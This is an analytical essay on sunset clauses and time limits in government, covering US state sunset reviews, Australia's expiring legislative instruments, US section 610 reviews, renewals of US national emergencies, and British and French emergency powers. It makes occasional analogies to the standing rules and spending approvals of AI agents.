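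Arkansas scheduled 136 agencies for sunset review in 1979 and 89 in 1981. It audited the performance of fewer than one in ten, and in 1981 it renewed 81 of the 89 unchanged. Complaints about the time involved led to a repeal bill that year, which failed only because of a clerical error.

Most of the Alabama votes must have been routine renewals, since nobody can examine the case for keeping an agency in under a minute. Someone whose AI agent presents every expiring rule on the same day will also struggle to examine each one, which is an argument for staggering the expiry dates.

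States that kept their sunset laws often dealt with overload by scaling back reviews. Colorado and Florida lengthened their cycles from six years to ten. Tennessee varied the effort by agency, spending 6,000 hours on its mental health department and fewer than 50 on four small agricultural boards. That seems better than giving every agency the same shallow review, although someone has to decide in advance which agencies matter.

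South Carolina's legislature ended its sunset review program in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than the state gained by eliminating programs. This was predictable for a program aimed at licensing. Licensing boards often fund themselves through fees, so closing one saves the state budget little, even if it saves customers a lot.

North Carolina's sunset program ended because of which agencies it reviewed. In 1981 its commission was reviewing the bodies that oversee lawyers and doctors, and both professions objected strongly to its recommendations. The legislature took away the commission's staff before it could finish its reports and repealed the automatic termination of agencies.

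Legislative capacity was a factor in most of these cases. Daniels cites research showing that sunset laws appealed most to weak legislatures, which wanted more control over the executive. But part-time legislators with few staff were also the least able to do the reviews. Kearney found that the states that dropped out, apart from Illinois, had little capacity to do reviews. Texas also has a part-time legislature, but it gave the work to a permanent staff, which had 19 people by 1981.

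### The claim that sunset laws raised incomes

*An Iridescent Sunset* (Jones and Quandt, 2025) reports by far the largest benefit anyone has claimed for sunset laws. It uses data on US states from 1963 to 2022 to estimate how economic output changed after a state adopted one. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, Quandt puts the average gain at about 27% of real GDP per person, or roughly $9,000, within ten years of adoption.

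Jones and Quandt made the estimate using difference-in-differences. They took the change in output per person after a state adopted a sunset law and subtracted the change over the same years in comparison states. The result measures the law's effect only if the two groups would have grown in parallel without the law, at least after allowing for measured differences between them.

Anyone comparing states that adopted sunset laws in the late 1970s with states that did not could easily mistake the effects of an energy boom for effects of the laws. Alaska adopted its law in 1977, the year oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. Louisiana, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming, which also produce oil and gas, adopted theirs between 1976 and 1979, shortly before or during a steep rise in oil prices. Michigan, Ohio and New York, where heavy industry was struggling, were among the states that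 did not adopt sunset laws.

The estimates also vary widely. The abstract that Quandt and Jones posted with their data in 2026 gives a gain of 59.8%, or $14,000, more than double the percentage in the Archbridge summary. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* gives a range of 27% to 60%. Some groups of adopting states show small or negative effects. When Jones and Quandt left out states without a good match, the average gain became "meaningfully smaller", and Quandt accepts that a subset of states drove the largest estimates.

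Even the lower figure is hard to believe. A 27% gain over ten years would have required about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, more than doubling the usual American growth rate. Texas has one of the strongest programs, and its commission claims savings of $1.1 billion over forty years, or about $35 per current resident. The gains could have come through private business instead, as they may have after Florida deregulated trucking. But raising a state's output by a quarter would take a great many reforms of that size, and the early reviews mostly dealt with small boards, some already defunct.

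Quandt is the chief economist of the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for changes in state policy, and Jones works at Vulcan Technologies. Their affiliations are a reason to look for independent replication, which they have made easier by publishing their data and code. They think sunset laws bring a one-time gain from clearing out low-value agencies. This explanation of the timing is more modest than the headline number, and it fits the early rush of terminations.

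Jones and Quandt also used synthetic control, which compares a state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same economic path before the law. Only Tennessee showed a robust gain by this method, of about $3,000 per person. The gain followed a 1991 law under which individual regulations expire unless the legislature renews them.

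## Regulations that expire and regulations that must be reviewed

Tennessee's 1991 law put the expiry date on each regulation instead of on the agency that writes it. Australia adopted automatic expiry for most of its national regulations in 2003. Since 1980, the US federal government has relied mainly on a weaker design, the review clause. Australia and the US federal government both chose a period of ten years, so the main difference is that, by default, a regulation expires under the Australian system and stays in force under the US one.

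### How Australian regulations expire

Australia's Legislation Act 2003 applies to "legislative instruments", the regulations and other binding rules that ministers and agencies make under powers delegated by Parliament. There are two expiry dates a year, 1 April and 1 October, and an instrument normally ends on the first of them to arrive once it has been registered for ten years. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025) gives the example of an instrument registered on 1 April 2015, which expires on 1 April 2025, and one registered a day later, which expires that October.

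About 18 months before each expiry date, the Attorney-General must give both houses of Parliament a list of the instruments due to expire. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's legislation, also sends agencies reminder lists 12 and six months ahead. The responsible agency reviews each instrument and repeals it if nobody needs it. If the agency wants to keep the rules, it must make and register a replacement before the old ones expire. It must generally consult and assess the effects as it would for a new regulation, and either house can usually veto the replacement.

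Amending an instrument does not restart its ten-year sunset period, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Repeal, Disallowance and Sunsetting*. This is sensible because an official who fixes one provision has no particular reason to reread the others. A software team can likewise edit its AI agent's instruction file every week without rereading a line written last year.

There are several ways to get more time.

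| Method | Who decides | Extra time | Parliamentary control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Attorney-General | Up to 2 years | Either house can veto a deferral of more than 12 months |
| Thematic review | Attorney-General | Up to 5 years | Either house can veto it |
| Rollover | Either house | 10 years | The house votes on the extension itself |
| Remaking | The minister or agency responsible | 10 years | Either house can usually veto the new instrument |

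A thematic review covers a group of related instruments, so the Attorney-General can give them all the same expiry date. An instrument can receive both a deferral and a new expiry date for a thematic review. One instrument on the Federal Register of Legislation's *List of legislative instruments due to sunset on 1 October 2027* was first due to expire in 2020 and then in 2025.

The official reason for choosing ten years was mostly workload. Four Australian states already had expiry schemes, with shorter terms. The national government's explanatory memorandum said that ten years would stop outdated instruments from persisting while leaving enough time to review and remake the useful ones. It added that a shorter period "would be more resource intensive."

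A statutory review in 2017 considered a shorter term but kept the existing one because almost all the submissions supported ten years, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *2021-2022 Review of the Legislation Act 2003* (2021). Most of the 25 submissions came from government departments and statutory bodies (Ramesh, *Legislation Amendment (Sunsetting Review and Other Measures) Bill 2018*, 2018). A shorter term would have given these bodies more work. The ten-year term is therefore poor evidence of how quickly regulations go out of date, and even poorer evidence of how long an AI agent's standing rules should last.

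### What happened to the listed instruments

By May 2017, 2,024 instruments had appeared on the lists. Stephen Argument advised the Senate committee that checks regulations, serving from 2013 to 2018. His paper *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset?* quotes the 2017 review's totals of 413 instruments that agencies let expire, 340 they repealed and 462 they replaced. If the categories do not overlap, 753 instruments ended without a replacement, which is 37% of all the listed instruments and 62% of those with a reported outcome.

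Even the lower figure is more than twice the share of Texas sunset reviews that ended an agency. But a regulation has no staff to defend it, and Australia was also clearing a backlog. The government had registered its older instruments in bulk on 1 January 2005, and the Act staggered their expiry dates, from April 2015 for those made before 1930 to April 2020 for the last group. Dropping a regulation from the 1920s takes little review. Some of the 340 repeals may also have been mergers, in which an agency moved the rules into another instrument.

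The totals do not account for 809 instruments. Many had probably not reached their expiry date, since the lists come out so early, and others may have received an extension or exemption.

The figure of 462 replacements is also hard to interpret, because it includes both instruments that agencies rewrote and instruments they copied. Argument describes a safety code for the maritime industry that was due to expire on 1 April 2017. The employment minister remade it on 23 March with its content unchanged, but for only two years, because a working group had not finished reviewing it. The code was more than 200 pages long, and its explanatory statement was two pages. This was a routine renewal, much like the short extensions of Section 702, but the shorter term kept some pressure on the working group to finish.

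The Attorney-General's portfolio, which runs the expiry scheme, did little better with its directions on government legal work. The Attorney-General deferred their expiry by a year, then replaced them three days before the new date, with further changes still to come. By contrast, the communications department used a one-year deferral of the copyright regulations to consult widely and publish a draft for comment, and it registered the replacement more than three months early.

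Argument chose the maritime code as one of the worst cases he could find, so it does not show how common copying is, though he cites eight other instruments as examples of a "quick-fix" approach. The next statutory review, due by October 2027, should have better evidence, because instruments that agencies remade in 2015 started to reach their second expiry date in 2025, and these include no backlog of rules from the 1920s.

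### The growing list of exemptions

The 2003 law exempted 50 types of instrument from expiry and let the government add more by regulation. The Attorney-General at the time said an exemption would be appropriate, for example, where expiry would undermine commercial certainty or where an instrument was clearly meant to last. The government's additions grew from six classes to 58 before a new regulation replaced them.

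Reforms that Parliament passed in 2015 moved most of the original exemptions out of the Act and into that new regulation. Ministers can now exempt an instrument without a bill, although either house can veto the change. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Legislation (Exemptions and Other Matters) Regulation 2015* (2015) originally listed 65 particular exemptions. The January 2026 version, the Federal Register of Legislation's *Legislation (Exemptions and Other Matters) Regulation 2015* (2026), lists 112. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Legislation (Exemptions and Other Matters) Amendment (Sunsetting Exemptions) Regulations 2025* (2025) added some of the latest exemptions in December 2025, including one for all regulations under the National Measurement Act.

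The number of entries is only a rough measure, because one entry may cover a single order and another many related regulations. Still, the newer entries include the main regulations on companies, workplace safety and medicines.

Many of the exempt instruments are protective rules, such as those on aviation safety and dangerous consumer products. People could get hurt if an agency missed the deadline for one of these. According to *Argument*, a rewrite of the civil aviation safety regulations was supposed to take two years but was apparently still unfinished after more than twenty. A ten-year deadline would have passed twice in that time, so the exemption was probably wise. But an exemption removes the only date by which someone has to re-examine the rule. A review clause would have kept a date without the risk of an accidental lapse.

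The 2017 review recommended allowing exemptions for large and complex instruments in certain circumstances. These instruments cost the most to remake, but their obsolete provisions are also the easiest to overlook. The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation takes a much stricter view. In *Inquiry into the Review of Historical Regulations*, its submission to a Northern Territory inquiry, it accepts exemptions only in exceptional circumstances that the government explains for each instrument. In 2021 it recommended repealing the exemptions regulation and putting any justified exemptions back into the Act. That June, the Senate passed a resolution on the importance of expiry to parliamentary scrutiny, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Resolutions relating to oversight of delegated legislation*. The regulation remains, however, and its list of exemptions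 has kept growing.

### The Migration Regulations

The best-known exemption is for the Migration Regulations 1994, which set the conditions for Australian visas. They were due to expire on 1 October 2018, but in late 2016 the government exempted them entirely and required a review every ten years instead. Nobody has to publish the results of the review or change anything because of it.

The immigration minister, Peter Dutton, defended the change in 2017. He argued that remaking the regulations would cost a lot and improve little, since the department amended them several times a year and had recently checked every provision for redundancy. New regulations would also need complicated transitional rules for undecided applications and would create uncertainty for millions of visa holders and applicants.

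Argument replies that many other agencies could say the same about their complicated regulations. He also finds the minister's case contradictory, because remaking the regulations should have been fairly easy if constant amendment had kept them up to date. He doubts that they were in good order, and points to a schedule of visa criteria so intricate that it is hard to amend, let alone understand.

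The contradiction is less complete than Argument suggests. Replacing even fully up-to-date visa rules would raise the question of which version covers people who have already applied. But that problem justifies a rollover, not a permanent exemption. Either house could have extended the existing regulations for ten years without remaking them, and another decision would then have been due in 2028. The immigration department complained that the six months the law allowed for arranging a rollover were too short for large instruments. Parliament removed that limit in 2018, after the exemption was in place.

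The Senate committee questioned ministers about the exemption for most of 2017. It gave notice of motions to veto the changes and found the ministers' answers unsatisfactory, but eventually withdrew the motions. It still objected that the exemption had effectively removed a large and important body of law from full parliamentary scrutiny. When the government exempted the main company regulations the same year, the committee added that examining amendments as they arise is no substitute for regularly examining a whole instrument.

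### A duty to review with no penalty

Section 610 of the US Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 covers regulations that have a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities", meaning small businesses, non-profits and local governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* (2008) explains that agencies must review each new one within ten years of publication and decide whether to keep, amend or repeal it. Reviewers consider, among other things, how much technology and economic conditions have changed. Every year, each agency must also publish a list of the rules it will review in the next twelve months. The list must describe each rule, explain why it is needed, state its legal basis and invite public comment, according to the statute's text in FindLaw's *Periodic review of rules* (2024).

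If an agency misses the deadline, the regulation stays in force.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the notices three times in the late 1990s. Agencies could announce their reviews in the Unified Agenda, a government-wide catalogue of planned regulations. The first audit, *Regulatory Flexibility Act*, found that only three of 58 agencies had listed any section 610 reviews, and none of their 21 notices met all the requirements. The second, *Regulatory Reform*, found that 31 of 34 entries in the October 1997 edition fell short of the requirements. About half of those 31 concerned rules that section 610 did not cover, and nearly all the rest announced something the agency had already done or decided to do. The third, *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (April 1999), found that only one of 31 entries in the November 1998 edition appeared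 to comply.

Altogether, four of the 86 entries passed. These audits are old, and they measured whether agencies gave proper notice, not whether they carried out reviews. An agency that failed may still have reviewed its rules carefully. But small businesses learn of a review from the notice, and they cannot easily comment on one that has already finished. The small number of entries is also significant, since the catalogue contained thousands.

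*Willful Blindness* (See, 2006) describes agencies as failing to comply with the review requirement. Agencies that did review their rules rarely acted on the results. *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews* (2021), by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, notes that agencies face no consequences for skipping a review and reports finding no court case that challenged a regulation on section 610 grounds.

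Agencies can also avoid the duty to review a rule by deciding that it does not affect enough small businesses. The law does not make clear whether they should consider the rule's effects when it was issued or at the time of the review. GAO asked Congress to settle the question but later closed the request because Congress had not acted. GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2025) found that agencies had certified 73% of a sample of rules from 2022 and 2023 as having no significant effect on small entities. Many of those certifications may be correct, but they suggest that section 610 applies to only a minority of new rules.

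The difference between Australia and the United States may come from who tracks the reviews as well as from the default outcome. Australian agencies made a decision on at least 1,215 instruments, or let them lapse, within about two years of the first main expiry date, whereas American agencies could ignore section 610 and carry on. In Australia, an official outside the agency publishes the list of instruments due to expire, and an office sends reminders. Section 610 leaves each agency to compile its own list. A duty to review might work better if someone outside the agency kept the list and sent reminders.

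European experience gives this idea some support. Many EU laws require the European Commission to report to the Parliament and the member states by a set date, so another institution is waiting for the result. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2018 that the Commission managed its reviews well on the whole, but that the EU institutions had no common definition of a review clause, which could make a clause's requirements unclear. Germany has a more uniform rule. Since 2013, federal ministries have had to evaluate significant new laws three to five years after they take effect. Significance is judged mainly by the expected cost of compliance.

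None of this shows that reviews lead to better rules. In a 2021 draft, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, called the results of reviewing old regulations "episodic and limited." It added that there had been little study of how well periodic review works.

### Adding expiry dates to existing American rules

In January 2021, on the last full day of the first Trump administration, the US health department published a rule that would have enforced section 610 by making most of the department's regulations expire unless it assessed them on schedule, generally every ten years. Officials would first have checked which regulations significantly affected small businesses, then fully reviewed those. The department would have had five years to finish the first assessment of regulations already more than ten years old.

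The rule covered thousands of regulations, including many on food, medicines and public health insurance. Santa Clara County in California and several health groups sued, partly because a regulation could have expired just because nobody reviewed it. The Biden administration postponed the rule and withdrew it in May 2022, before it took effect, so there is no evidence on whether the threat of expiry would have led to careful reviews or thousands of hurried ones.

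President Trump tried a harsher version in April 2025 with an executive order on energy regulation. It told ten agencies and offices, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to add expiry dates to regulations issued under a list of energy and environmental laws. Existing regulations would end one year after the new provisions took effect unless the agency extended them, and new regulations would last no more than five years. The agency would have to ask for public comment on a regulation's costs and benefits before it expired. The agency could then extend the date as often as it liked, by up to five years at a time.

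The order did not itself end any regulation, because each agency first has to amend its own rules. The one-year term looks far too short for serious review. Australian agencies get 18 months' notice of each expiry date, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel says they still often underestimate the work. An American agency with dozens of regulations expiring together would probably have to extend most of them in bulk or let some expire without much thought.

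Idaho has had a whole body of rules expire. Its administrative rules expire every year unless the legislature extends them, and for decades legislators routinely extended them all with a single bill. In April 2019 the two chambers disagreed over how much control each should have over new rules, and they adjourned without passing the bill. The state's entire administrative code, more than 8,000 pages, was due to expire on July 1.

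Governor Brad Little had less than three months to respond. He had already ordered agencies to cut red tape, and he now had them drop the rules they didn't want to keep and reissue the rest as temporary rules. This kept most of the code in force. By the end of the year, the governor's office said Idaho had cut or simplified 75% of its rules, a figure that counts rules with tidier wording as well as repealed ones.

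When Idaho's rules lapsed, the decision about which to reissue passed from the legislature to the governor's agencies. The state has since staggered its reviews, so agencies review about a fifth of the rules each year.

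## Emergency powers with time limits

The official who uses an emergency power often decides whether it continues. US presidents, for example, renew their own national emergencies every year. British ministers, by contrast, needed a vote in Parliament to keep their pandemic powers, and the French government needed a new law for each extension of the state of emergency that followed the Paris attacks of November 2015.

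### How a US national emergency starts and ends

A Senate committee began studying how to end the national emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950, which was thought to be the only one in force. The committee found that four were in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Congress then passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, which ended the powers from the old declarations with two years' notice and created a procedure for new declarations.

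The president starts by declaring an emergency, publishing the declaration and sending it to Congress. The declaration only lets the president use powers that Congress has written into other laws, and the president has to name the ones the government will use. Presidents usually choose the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most US sanctions, which lets them freeze foreign property and restrict dealings with foreign countries.

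The emergency ends on each anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the preceding 90 days "stating that such emergency is to continue," according to the text of the Act in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. The notice does not have to give reasons or evidence, and nobody has to approve it. The president must also report to Congress every six months on what the emergency has cost, under a section reprinted in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, but that report need not discuss whether the emergency still exists.

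An emergency declaration expires after one year unless the president renews it, which formally makes the limit a strict sunset clause. But the president, who would lose the power, can keep it by signing a page of text, much as an AI agent could if it were free to extend its own spending approval. President Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office in January 2025 and renewed it a year later with a notice in the Federal Register (2026) that blamed the previous administration and certain states for inadequate energy supply.

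### The Iran emergency of 1979

President Carter declared an emergency over Iran on November 14, 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the emergency is still in force. Trump renewed it on November 3, 2026, for the 47th time.

The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) gives two reasons in one sentence. Relations with Iran "have not yet normalized", and the two countries are still carrying out their January 1981 agreements. President Obama's notices gave the same reasons in almost the same words.

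The second reason has some merit, because the 1981 agreements set up a tribunal in The Hague to settle claims between the two countries, and ending the emergency might weaken the legal basis for carrying out those agreements. But that is a reason to pass an ordinary law on Iranian claims. The renewal looks routine, since nothing in the notice suggests that anyone considered whether a 47-year-old emergency was still the right tool.

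A second Iran emergency dates from March 15, 1995, and presidents renew it separately. According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, it technically lapsed for two months in 2018. Obama had renewed it early, on January 13, 2017, a week before he left office, and the next notice came in March 2018. The Brennan Center seems to count the year from the date of Obama's notice. Under the Act, the year runs from the anniversary of the declaration, which would leave no gap. Any scheme that allows early renewal needs to specify whether the new term runs from the renewal notice or from the anniversary.

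### How many emergencies are in force

The Brennan Center's table listed 91 declarations as of late June 2026, 47 of them as in force. Presidents had renewed 44 of these within the past year, and the other three were less than a year old. Twelve of the 47 had lasted more than twenty years.

Published totals differ. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, for example, gives 48. One likely cause is six recent declarations for which the table records neither a renewal nor an end. Some of them amended or expanded an earlier emergency, so a notice renewing the earlier one may also cover them. If all six are in force, the total is 53.

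The remaining 38 have ended. Presidents revoked 32 of them and Congress terminated one. The other five passed an anniversary without a renewal notice, which under the Act ends an emergency automatically. One of these emergencies was declared for the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and its main powers had stopped being useful. Trump declared two others in 2020, on electricity grid equipment and critical minerals. Their first anniversaries fell after President Biden took office, so a different president decided whether to renew them.

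The number of revocations overstates how often emergency powers ended, because presidents sometimes replaced one declaration with another. The table has six entries titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", dated between 1983 and 2001. Congress had repeatedly let the law on export controls expire, and presidents used emergency powers to keep its regulations in force. Congress passed a permanent replacement for most of that law in 2018, but Trump renewed the 2001 emergency in August 2025.

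### What Congress has done with its six-month duty

The Act also requires each chamber of Congress, within six months of a declaration and in every six-month period after that, to "meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that members were deliberately forcing themselves to confront emergencies periodically.

Congress has mostly not held the six-month reviews of national emergencies that the National Emergencies Act requires. The Congressional Research Service found that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980 and reported no reason to end it. The researchers found no public record that Congress or any committee met to discuss ending any emergency over the next 25 years. The Iran emergency alone has now lasted 94 six-month periods.

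The National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* interprets the Act as requiring a vote every six months, but Congress has treated it as allowing one if a member proposes it. The emergency continues even if Congress ignores the duty, so the provision works like the review clause in section 610 and has had much the same result.

Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to end an emergency against the president's wishes. The original Act let them end one by simple majority, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not override the executive in this way, and in 1985 Congress changed the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that it made little practical difference, since Congress and a determined president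 would reach an impasse either way.

In February 2019, Trump declared a national emergency at the border after Congress refused him the money he wanted for a wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed, 59 to 41. Under the National Emergencies Act as originally passed in 1976, those votes would have ended it. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's override vote got 248 votes, well short of two-thirds. Congress passed a second resolution that September, and Trump vetoed that one too.

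By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and one had become law. Biden signed it on April 10, 2023, ending the COVID-19 emergency a month before the May 11 date his administration had already announced.

Congress does not seem to want most of these emergencies gone. In July 2023 the House voted on resolutions to end five old ones, concerning Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria, after half an hour of debate on each. None got more than 30 votes in favor, and each had at least 381 against. Most members evidently wanted to keep the sanctions. If the same is true of other sanctions emergencies, Congress could write those sanctions into ordinary law, and the annual notices mainly let it avoid that work.

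### How the House stopped the clock

The Act has a fast track so that party leaders cannot keep a resolution from reaching a vote. A committee gets 15 calendar days to consider it, after which any member of the House can move to bring it to the floor. But each chamber controls its own rules, and the House has found a way to suspend the fast track.

In February 2025 Trump declared an emergency over drugs entering from Canada and used it to impose tariffs. In March, House Republicans passed a resolution under which the remaining days of the session did not count as calendar days under the National Emergencies Act, so the Act's 15-day deadline could not run out that session. They did the same in April to protect the emergency behind Trump's worldwide "reciprocal" tariffs, and again in September, according to Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026).

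Democrats had used milder versions. In 2019, after holding their vote on the border emergency, they turned off the fast track for any further resolution on that emergency. In 2021 they turned off the fast track for the COVID-19 emergency.

The Republican block expired in February 2026. Speaker Mike Johnson tried to extend it into the summer, but three Republicans joined every Democrat to defeat the extension 217 to 214, as The Daily Signal's *House Votes to Revoke Trump’s Tariff Power* (2026) reported. The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canada emergency, according to Fortune's *Trump tariffs on Canada slapped down in 219-211 bipartisan vote* (2026). Six Republicans voted in favour and one Democrat voted against, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump’s Canada Tariffs* (2026).

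That was far from enough to override a veto. Nine days later the Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 law did not authorize tariffs, and customs officers stopped collecting them on February 24, after about a year.

Some Republicans want to reverse the default. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026), a draft bill that Representative Chip Roy posted in June, would let a president renew an emergency only if Congress also passed a joint resolution of approval. A president would then need a majority in both chambers to keep an emergency in place, whereas today opponents need two-thirds to end one.

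### A tariff limit the president could not extend

After losing in the Supreme Court, Trump turned to section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the president impose a surcharge of up to 15% on imports for at most 150 days to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems. Only an act of Congress can extend that period.

Trump imposed a 10% surcharge on most imports from February 24, 2026, according to White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* (2026). Congress did not extend it, and it ended on July 24 after running for the full 150 days. The Court of International Trade had ruled against the surcharge while it was in effect, and the government's appeal was still pending in late August, according to Strix's *The Section 122 Surcharge Ended July 24, 2026* (2026).

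The limit held even though the president plainly wanted to keep his tariffs. But the administration used the five months to prepare replacements. TariffsAPI's *The Section 122 reciprocal surcharge ends July 24* (2026) reports that new duties on goods from 60 economies, under a different section of the same Act, took effect the day the surcharge ended. BRG's *Beyond the Surcharge* describes the replacements as more durable. The laws behind them generally require an investigation before the government can impose duties, so the deadline pushed the administration towards a procedure with more scrutiny, though for importers little may have changed besides the tariff's name.

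### Britain's six-monthly votes

The Coronavirus Act 2020 went through the British Parliament in under a week and became law on 25 March 2020. Most of its temporary powers had a two-year limit. Members of Parliament thought that was too long to wait, so ministers agreed to a House of Commons vote every six months. If the Commons voted against continuing the temporary powers, ministers would have 21 days to end them. Ministers also had to report every two months on how they were using the powers.

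The Commons renewed the powers three times. In September 2020 it did so by 330 votes to 24, after a 90-minute debate. In March 2021 the vote was 484 to 76, and members debated the renewal alongside several other pandemic measures. In October 2021 the motion passed without a recorded vote.

Members could only accept or reject the temporary powers as a package, which made rejection very unlikely. Voting no in 2020 would have ended emergency help for hospitals and courts as well as the powers that critics disliked. The vote also did not cover England's main lockdown rules, because ministers had made those under a public health law from 1984. Many members used the September debate to complain about rules that the motion could not change.

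The powers shrank instead because ministers could end individual provisions early. In 2021 they ended many, including a much-criticized power to detain people who might be infectious. The regular reports and approaching votes may have encouraged this, since ministers seeking renewal would rather not defend powers that nobody needs.

Most of the remaining provisions expired on schedule in March 2022. Ministers extended a few on courts and inquests by up to six months while Parliament finished permanent legislation. That legislation included wider use of video links in criminal courts, a change that had proved useful apart from the pandemic.

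### France's state of emergency

A 1955 law lets the French government declare a state of emergency for twelve days. Only Parliament can extend it, by passing a law that sets a new end date. President François Hollande's government declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015, which allowed the authorities to put people under house arrest and search homes without a judge's approval.

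Parliament extended the emergency six times, to almost two years. It did not always act quickly, and it sometimes changed the terms. The first extension widened the grounds for house arrest but removed an old power to control the press. The third, in May 2016, left out the power to conduct searches, which had become less productive as likely targets learned to expect them.

On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week, both chambers had voted to extend the emergency by six months and restore the searches.

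France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, once a new counter-terrorism law was in place. The law made versions of several emergency powers available outside an emergency. The interior minister could confine a suspect to a town instead of a house, and the police needed a judge's approval for searches. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

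The French government had to win six votes to keep its state of emergency in force, while an American president would have needed only a couple of notices over the same period. The votes produced some real changes, including an important one to the judge's role in searches, but the emergency ended only after the government had secured much of what it wanted in ordinary law.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

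In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article in the Yale Law Journal, the American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to renew over time. A president could act alone for a week or two after a major terrorist attack. A simple majority in Congress could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. Ackerman called this a "supermajoritarian escalator".

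A president with a loyal majority can win ordinary renewals indefinitely. Under the escalator, the president would soon need opposition votes, and would know this from the first day. Ackerman also wanted opposition members to hold most seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, so that they would have the information to judge it.

The French votes roughly illustrate how the escalator might work. The thresholds below are matched to the extensions in order, although most extensions lasted longer than Ackerman would allow.

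| Extension | Vote in the National Assembly | Share in favour | Ackerman's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 551–6 | 99% | over 50% |
| February 2016 | 212–31 | 87% | 60% |
| May 2016 | 46–20 | 69.7% | 70% |
| July 2016 | 489–26 | 95% | 80% |
| December 2016 | 288–32 | 90% | 80% |
| July 2017 | 137–13 | 91% | 80% |

Only the May 2016 extension falls short of the escalator's threshold, by a fraction of a percentage point. Fewer than 70 of the Assembly's 577 members voted on it, and the government would have brought in more of its supporters if it had needed them. The other extensions passed the threshold easily. An escalator restrains a government only when the opposition is willing to vote no, and few politicians want to do that soon after an attack. David Cole, a civil liberties lawyer, argued in his reply to Ackerman that legislators readily support measures that burden foreigners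 and unpopular minorities, so requiring large majorities may not protect the people most at risk.

Higher thresholds also give power to small groups. At 80%, 21 of the 100 US senators could end an emergency that everyone else thought necessary, or demand something unrelated for their votes. The quarrel over Section 702 and a presidential appointment shows this is a realistic concern even with ordinary majorities. Ackerman accepted the risk because he thought an emergency that could not keep broad support should end.

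A government can also avoid rising vote thresholds by using a different law. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts 21 days. A majority in the National Assembly can extend it by up to three months, and each later extension needs 60%. When COVID-19 arrived, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. A minister then extended it month by month until April 2022 with no vote in the Assembly, so the 60% rule never applied. The choice was defensible because a state of disaster, unlike a state of emergency, did not allow the government to suspend constitutional rights.

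France's 2017 law suggests that governments could also avoid Ackerman's escalator by moving emergency powers into ordinary law. The National Assembly passed it at first reading by 415 votes to 127, or 77%, which was more than enough for an ordinary law but too little for a late renewal under Ackerman's scheme. A government that needs 80% to renew an emergency but only 51% to make the emergency powers permanent has a strong reason to make them permanent. An escalator would therefore need some limit on moving emergency powers into ordinary law. That limit is hard to write because some of those powers, like the use of video links in British courts, are worth keeping.

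### Whether time limits make emergency powers seem normal

Molloy argues in *Approach with Caution* (2021) that sunset clauses can make the problem worse if nobody reviews the powers properly. The promise of an end date helps a government obtain exceptional powers. If renewal is then easy, the powers stay, and people come to accept them as normal. In the foreword to the later study by Molloy and colleagues, Lord Norton, a British constitutional scholar, describes how this can happen. Legislators take much of a bill on trust because they expect to review it later, but the review turns out to be a short, poorly attended debate.

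The US emergencies and France's 2017 law fit this account well. The French law had an expiry date, but it was extended once and then made permanent. Britain's 90-minute debate is the kind of review Norton had in mind.

But most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers ended on or before the date Parliament had set. The import surcharge ended at its limit, and the swine flu emergency ended because nobody renewed it. These cases are evidence against the general claim that temporary powers become permanent. In two of them, a disease had become less dangerous or more manageable, so the government had little reason to keep the powers. Threats from terrorism and hostile foreign governments don't subside in the same way, so a president renewing the Iran emergency each November can truthfully write that relations with Iran are not normal.

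It is also hard to know what would have happened without the end dates. A government frightened by an attack or a pandemic will usually get its powers either way, and under a permanent law it could not lose a renewal vote or forget to give a required notice. Molloy's argument is strongest where the sunset clause persuaded legislators to accept a power they would otherwise have refused or narrowed. The British members who won a concession by pressing for six-monthly votes might have used the same leverage to demand a separate vote on each power, which would have let them keep the help for hospitals and end the detention power a year sooner.

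## How to tell reconsideration from routine renewal

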